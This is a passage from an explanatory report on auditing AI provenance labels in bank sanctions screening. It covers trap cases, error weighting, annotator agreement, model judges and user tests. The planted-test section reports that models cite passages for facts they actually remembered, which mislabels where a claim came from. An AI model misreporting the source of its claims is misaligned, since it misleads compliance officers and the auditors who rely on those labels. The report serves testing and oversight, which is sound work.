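A bank could adopt all of these labels, notices and locks and still hold payments because of a string match, so it has to test separately whether the labels are true, whether readers understand them, and whether the labels improve readers' decisions. Good results on one test don't guarantee good results on the next. In Detroit, the warning on the match report was true and easy to understand, but the police still arrested Robert Williams.

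### Planted test cases

An ordinary week's work may contain only a handful of difficult cases, so the auditor should plant some with known answers.

| Trap | What the auditor plants | What the output should report |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong firm | Minutes imposing sanctions on a Halden Marine with a different registration number | A name match, but not this customer |
| Term quoted only to be denied | A press release: "Rumours of sanctions against Halden Marine are false" | The firm denies it; no finding of sanctions |
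| Contradicting document | An agenda item, "Sanctions against Halden Marine", and minutes recording their rejection | The committee rejected sanctions |
| Empty search | Eleven readable files that never mention the firm | No mention in the 11 files searched |
| Failed search | The same files on a server that doesn't respond | The search failed, so the question is open |
| Altered fact | A famous company's founding year, changed in every document | The altered year, or the real one labelled "recalled" |

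Each trap needs to be paired with a similar case in which the hit is real, such as minutes that do record sanctions against the right firm. Otherwise a system that marked every hit "unsettled" would get a perfect score. The auditor should give credit only when the system gets both cases right, as Yadav and Bhardwaj did with their pairs of sentences.

The altered fact tests whether the system labels a remembered claim "retrieved". *Cited but Unused* (2026) describes a similar test on six small open models. After a model asserted a fact, the researchers removed that fact from every passage that contained it. If the model still asserted the fact, it must have remembered it. The four largest models attached a citation to between 89 and 100 percent of these remembered claims, about as often as to claims they had taken from the passages. A system that labels every cited claim "retrieved" would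 therefore fail the altered-fact test nearly every time.

Traps also have to be as hard as real mistakes. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, measured what happens when they are too easy. Their software scores how well a passage supports a claim and flags low scores for review. To set the threshold, they collected *n* claims with passages that did not support them, sorted the scores from lowest to highest, and took the score in position

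*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up,

where *α* is the share of unsupported claims they were willing to miss. With 99 claims and *α* at 0.1, *k* is 90. A new unsupported claim of the same kind is equally likely to land in any of the 100 possible positions among those scores, so the software catches it at least 90 percent of the time.

The words "of the same kind" matter because a threshold set on easy traps can miss harder errors. Goo and colleagues had set their threshold using unrelated passages from the right research paper, which are easy to reject. They then tried it on claims that human annotators had marked unsupported, where the passage was on the right topic but didn't back the specific claim. The threshold was meant to catch 90 percent, but it caught 37 percent of these claims. A bank would similarly overestimate how many errors it catches if its wrong-firm traps all involved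 a bakery called Halden. Its own past mistakes, including the false hits from the investigated sample described earlier, make better traps.

Even good traps show only how the system handles traps, so the auditor also needs a random sample of ordinary outputs to estimate how often the system's labels are wrong in normal use.

### Counting errors by direction

Suppose two systems each label 200 claims and each get 20 wrong:

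| Error | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Inference labelled "retrieved" | 16 | 2 |
| Retrieved statement labelled "inference" | 4 | 18 |

Both systems are 90 percent accurate, but System B is much safer. Marking a sentence from the minutes as "inference" wastes a little of the reader's time on checking the reasoning. But when an inference is marked "retrieved", the reader has no reason to look for a faulty step and may repeat the inference as the committee's own finding. If the bank considers the second error ten times as serious, System A scores 164 and System B scores 38, where lower is better. The factor of ten is a choice, so the auditor should publish the full table as well as the weighted score.

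Software can check some labels without judgment. The system in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) keeps a quotation only if it has at least two words and eight characters and its words appear consecutively in the cited passage. The check ignores differences in spacing and in the style of quotation marks and dashes. It catches invented quotations but not misleading cuts. For example, "The committee considered sanctions against Halden Marine" would pass because it appears word for word in the minutes, even though it omits the rejection.

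*Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) proposes a test that its authors have not yet run on language models. The auditor asks the question again, gives the model only the quotation it cited, and counts the answers that no longer follow. This could catch the badly shortened quotation, because nobody could tell from it what the committee decided.

A sample with no errors can still come from a system that makes them. If the true error rate were 3 percent, the chance of finding no errors in 100 claims would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. By the same standard, finding no errors in 25 claims of a given type allows a true rate of about 11 percent, and getting the limit down to 1 percent takes about 300 claims. The claims should also come from different answers, because one failed search can make ten labels wrong.

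### Whether annotators agree

Ordinary outputs don't come with correct labels, so people have to assign them. At least two annotators should label each claim independently, without seeing the system's label. If they often disagree, the definitions are too vague to judge whether the system's labels are right.

Raw agreement can look better than it is, because annotators who guessed would sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

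*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each label half the claims "retrieved" and half "inference". By chance they would agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50 percent. If they actually agree on 80 percent, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Kappa is harder to interpret when one label dominates. Suppose each annotator calls 90 of 100 claims supported and 10 unsupported, and they agree on 85 of the supported claims and 5 of the unsupported ones. They agree 90 percent of the time, but chance agreement is 82 percent, so kappa is only 0.44. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which had annotators score summaries of legal reasoning, warns that kappa is unstable and uninformative on its own in such cases. A simple remedy is to report agreement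 for each label separately. Here, 170 of the 180 "supported" labels (94 percent) have a matching label from the other annotator, but only 10 of the 20 "unsupported" labels (50 percent) do. The second figure matters more because the audit is meant to find unsupported claims.

### How reliably people apply ICD 203

Evaluators at ODNI score finished intelligence reports against the standards in ICD 203. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018) present what they describe as the first experiments on whether different people give the same scores. They adapted ODNI's scoring guide, in which evaluators rate a report on criteria such as sourcing, uncertainty and logic, mostly on a scale from poor to excellent. The experiments used reports on invented intelligence problems.

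In the first experiment, 41 postgraduate students read the guide for about half an hour and then scored 27 reports, with three students scoring each report. In the second, 36 other students also spent 45 minutes in small groups agreeing on scores for a practice report. In a larger follow-up, *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues gave 15 people two hours of training and had each of them score 64 reports.

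All three measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between reports rather than between raters. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.60 or more are good.

| Experiment | Raters per report | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, no group practice | 3 | 0.29 |
| 2018, with group practice | 3 | 0.61 |
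| 2019, one rater's score | 1 | 0.37 |
| 2019, average of three | 3 | 0.61 |
| 2019, average of fifteen | 15 | 0.90 |

The jump from 0.29 to 0.61 is weaker evidence for training than it looks. The second figure is based on ten reports, and its plausible range runs from below zero to 0.89. The researchers also chose reports on which the first group had agreed least, so some improvement was likely anyway. The students who practised together then scored the same report, so any misreading of the guide they shared would have counted as agreement. The 2019 study used more reports, did not select them for disagreement, and found the same figure for three raters. But its raters had also trained together, so a shared misreading could have raised their agreement too.

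The raters scored whole reports, and none of them was a professional evaluator of intelligence. People may well agree more often on whether one sentence is a quotation. But the practice session did not noticeably improve agreement on separating information from judgments, the criterion closest to an origin label. A bank should therefore not rely on one person's labels. Three annotators per claim is a sensible minimum until the bank has measured agreement on its own material.

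A bank should also remove vague labels before it hires more annotators. In the 2019 study, dropping the criterion on visual material raised the three-rater figure from 0.61 to 0.76, about as much as doubling the number of raters. Sarkar and colleagues propose a written guide with definitions, examples, counterexamples and decision rules, followed by a study of which labels annotators confuse. A bank could use that study to decide which labels to merge.

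Some of the 2019 raters complained about "box-ticking". One felt that the guide "rewarded just putting headings and separating information", even when a report did this badly. An audit of AI labels could easily make the same mistake by checking whether every claim has a label but not whether the label is right.

Annotators can also agree and all be wrong. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue that intelligence agencies adopted their standards without systematically testing them, relying on the authority of respected insiders, and that some of these standards may make analysis worse. That is a good reason to test the decisions people make using the labels, as well as the labels themselves.

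### Language models as judges of support

Three people can't read every output, so most developers use a language model to judge whether a source supports a claim. The largest comparison of such a model with human judges comes from a competition at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology organizes. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the institute's trained assessors on answers from 45 systems. Both graded whether the cited passage gave each sentence full, partial or no support.

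GPT-4o and the humans gave the same grade 56 percent of the time. Chance agreement would be about 34 percent, given how often each used the three grades, so kappa is only about 0.33. GPT-4o was also more lenient, finding no support for 18 percent of the sentences, compared with 35 percent for the humans.

The human assessors were not always right, though. An independent person re-read a sample of the disagreements and agreed with GPT-4o on 51 percent of them and with the original assessor on 31 percent. Some assessors had apparently missed support in the middle or at the end of a passage, while GPT-4o sometimes gave partial credit to a passage that only shared the sentence's theme. When assessors saw GPT-4o's grade before giving their own, agreement rose to 72 percent. Those assessors worked on different topics, so seeing the grades may not explain the whole increase, but the increase is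 still a strong reason to hide the system's labels from annotators.

Models do better at ranking whole systems. GPT-4o ranked them in much the same order as the humans did. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found the same with GPT-OSS 120B, a newer open model, in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, though the model's scores still differed from the humans' on individual topics. So a model judge can help a developer decide which of two versions is better, but it is much less reliable for deciding whether a compliance officer can act on a particular sentence.

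The choice of judge also has a large effect on the published error rate. When Goo and colleagues ran five automatic judges on answers about scientific papers, the judges marked from about 3 to about 18 percent of citations as unsupported. Much of the difference came from strict judges rejecting good citations. In a closer comparison of three judges, agreement was between 0.90 and 0.96 on supported citations but only 0.27 to 0.30 on unsupported ones. GPT-4o, which was lenient at TREC, was strict here and accepted only 46 percent of the scientific claims that humans had marked as supported, so a developer can't assume that a judge will err in the same direction on a new task.

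Other recent results are much better. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a model and two people judged whether word-for-word quotations supported 70 clinical claims, and kappa was between 0.81 and 0.86 for every pair of raters. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports 0.79 to 0.88 for a small OpenAI model sorting citation failures into defined categories. The task is probably easier with a short quotation and a narrow question than with a long passage and a general question about support.

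Measured agreement can also depend on the human standard used. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found a median kappa of 0.78 between models and experts. But one model judge agreed with at least one expert 83 percent of the time and with the majority of experts only 51 percent.

Adding more models may not help. In *HALLMARK* (2026), three models checked whether 132 references were real and agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.24. Their majority vote was right 72 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 87 percent of the time.

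Auditors should give the model less to judge. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes a check of reference lists in which plain text comparison settled 94 percent of the fields. On a sample that a person also labelled, the model judge matched the person's labels 80 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.67. Two of the nine fields accounted for much of the disagreement, and without them kappa rose to 0.84. An auditor who breaks down agreement by type of claim can send the types with the most disagreement to people and leave the rest to the model. Anyone who publishes an error rate should name the judge, give its instructions, and report its agreement with human labels on a few hundred claims.

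### Comparing marked and unmarked outputs

To test whether officers understand the marking, the auditor can show them a marked answer and ask factual questions about it, such as whether "retrieved" means that somebody has confirmed the statement, which sentences nobody has checked, and what the committee decided. Asking officers whether the labels are clear is much less useful, because people can be confidently wrong about what a label means.

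To test decisions, the auditor randomly assigns officers to see the same answers with or without marks. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) has a similar comparison, between people who review court cases with an AI system's recommendations and people who review them unaided. For the bank, the main measures would be:

- how often officers treat a mention as a finding, for example by holding a payment because of the denied rumour
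- how often they reject a sound judgment
- how long they take, recorded separately for traps and ordinary cases

The second measure matters because any warning can reduce the first kind of error by making people suspicious of everything. Suppose marks cut the share of mentions treated as findings from 30 to 15 percent but raise the share of sound judgments rejected from 10 to 16 percent. If half the test cases are mentions, the overall error rate falls from 20 to 15.5 percent. But if only a tenth of the bank's real cases are mentions, the error rate there rises from 12 to 15.9 percent. The auditor therefore has to recalculate the test results for the real mix of cases.

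A third group should see the same number of marks placed on random claims, because randomly placed hedges improved accuracy in the medical experiment described earlier. If random marks work as well as true ones, marking the right claims adds nothing. This group must work only on past or invented cases, since the marks would mislead anyone making a real decision.

Such a test needs more people than most design teams recruit. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 30 to 20 percent, the test needs about 290 decisions on mentions in each group. It needs more if each officer makes several, because one person's decisions tend to be alike. The auditor should also repeat the test after a few months of daily use, a period the published experiments on readers did not cover.

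The time officers take is the easiest measure to misread. Good marks should slow officers down on the traps but not on sound answers. If officers become faster on everything, they may be checking less.

### Signs of failure in daily use

Between audits, the software's own logs can show that the marking has stopped working:

- **Nearly every claim has the same label.** If 97 percent of claims are "retrieved", either the work is very uniform or the system uses the label whenever it finds a citation. A few altered facts would show which.
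- **Labels never change after review.** The system might be right every time, but reviewers may also be approving labels without reading the claims. Adding some deliberately wrong labels to the review queue would settle it.
- **Users act before they open the source.** The log might show that an officer released a payment at 10:02 and opened the minutes at 10:05, or never opened them. This is harmless if the answer already displayed the sentence that mattered, so the auditor should count only cases where it didn't.
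- **The exception becomes the routine.** The payment lock accepts a manager's name in place of the missing checks. If officers enter a name more often than they open the missing files, the lock is only recording who skipped the check.
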